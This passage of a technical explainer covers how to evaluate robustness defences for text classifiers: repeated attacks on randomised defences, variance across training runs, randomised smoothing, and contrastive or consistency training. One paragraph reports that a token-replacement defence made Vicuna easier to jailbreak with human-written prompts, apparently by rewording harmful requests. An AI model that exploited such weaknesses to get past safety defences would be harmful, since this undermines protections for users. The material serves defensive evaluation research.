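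An attack on a randomised defence can also succeed by chance. When Moon and colleagues resubmitted texts that had fooled their classifier, it labelled most of them correctly on any given run. A good test therefore involves submitting each attacked text many times and reporting how often it fools the classifier.

#### Would another training run give the same result?

A single result, or the best of several, isn't enough to show that a training method works. Moon and colleagues trained BERT three times with each method on IMDB, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy under TextFooler attack ranged from 0.5% to 26.4% with InfoBERT and from 0.5% to 10.5% with FreeLB, but varied by less than two points with their own method. Their main comparison uses the best run for InfoBERT and FreeLB.

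Small gains from contrastive training are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Meng and colleagues found that adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points, much less than the variation between runs of InfoBERT or FreeLB.

#### Does the defence make another attack easier?

A test of a defence's robustness has to include the undefended model's result for every attack. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that randomly replaces tokens and then repairs the text. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, it stopped at least 90% of several kinds of automated attack on Vicuna. But against an attack that uses human-written prompts, Vicuna resisted 66% of the time without the defence and only 16% with it. They suspect that the repair step sometimes makes a harmful request less obviously harmful by rewording it.

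### Combining smoothing with contrastive training

A smoothed classifier's guarantee holds for any base classifier, so a builder can train the base classifier to give steadier answers without invalidating the proof.

One way to make a model's answers steadier when words are missing is to make two randomly masked or shortened copies of each training text and use them as a positive pair in a contrastive loss. Consistency training is similar, but instead of comparing the copies' vectors, it penalises the model for giving them different label probabilities. With either method, the training copies should have the same kind of noise as the copies used in randomised smoothing's vote. SCAL's pairs use shifted embeddings, so there is no particular reason to expect SCAL to make answers steadier when words are missing.

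For text, a much steadier classifier may have only a slightly larger certified radius. Suppose there are two labels and the program deletes 90% of the words in each copy. If training raises the lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote from 85% to 95%, the certified radius rises from four edits to five, and the maximum possible is six. With Gaussian noise and σ = 0.5, the same improvement would raise the radius from 0.52 to 0.82.

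Training a model to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose it correctly labels 60% of the copies of one review and 40% of the copies of another. Training for consistency may raise the first figure to 100% and lower the second to 0%. The first review then gets a larger certificate, but the second gets one for the wrong label. A model can also become perfectly consistent by giving every text the same label, so the training still needs a classification loss.

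Consistency can also conflict with using the evidence in a text. If "dull" is the only word that makes a review negative, a copy that shows the word should get a different answer from one that hides it. Training the model to treat the two copies alike may teach it to ignore the word. The builder therefore has to monitor clean accuracy while increasing the weight of the contrastive or consistency loss.

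*RUSH* reported good results on images from combining contrastive pre-training with smoothing. For text, a brief search found no experiment measuring whether contrastive training enlarges the certificates of a smoothed classifier. Moon and colleagues come close by training a classifier with Gaussian noise, masked words and embeddings shifted along the gradient. But they don't use a contrastive loss, and they measure accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. Their main comparisons also don't separate the effect of the shifted embeddings from that of the noise.

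Researchers could test the contrastive loss directly by training two versions of the same base classifier on noisy text, one with the ordinary classification loss and one with a contrastive loss added. They would then certify both using the same number of noisy copies of each input, repeat the training several times, and report clean accuracy alongside certified accuracy at each radius. Comparing the contrastive model only with one trained on clean text wouldn't be enough, because training on noisy text can by itself improve the smoothed classifier's vote.
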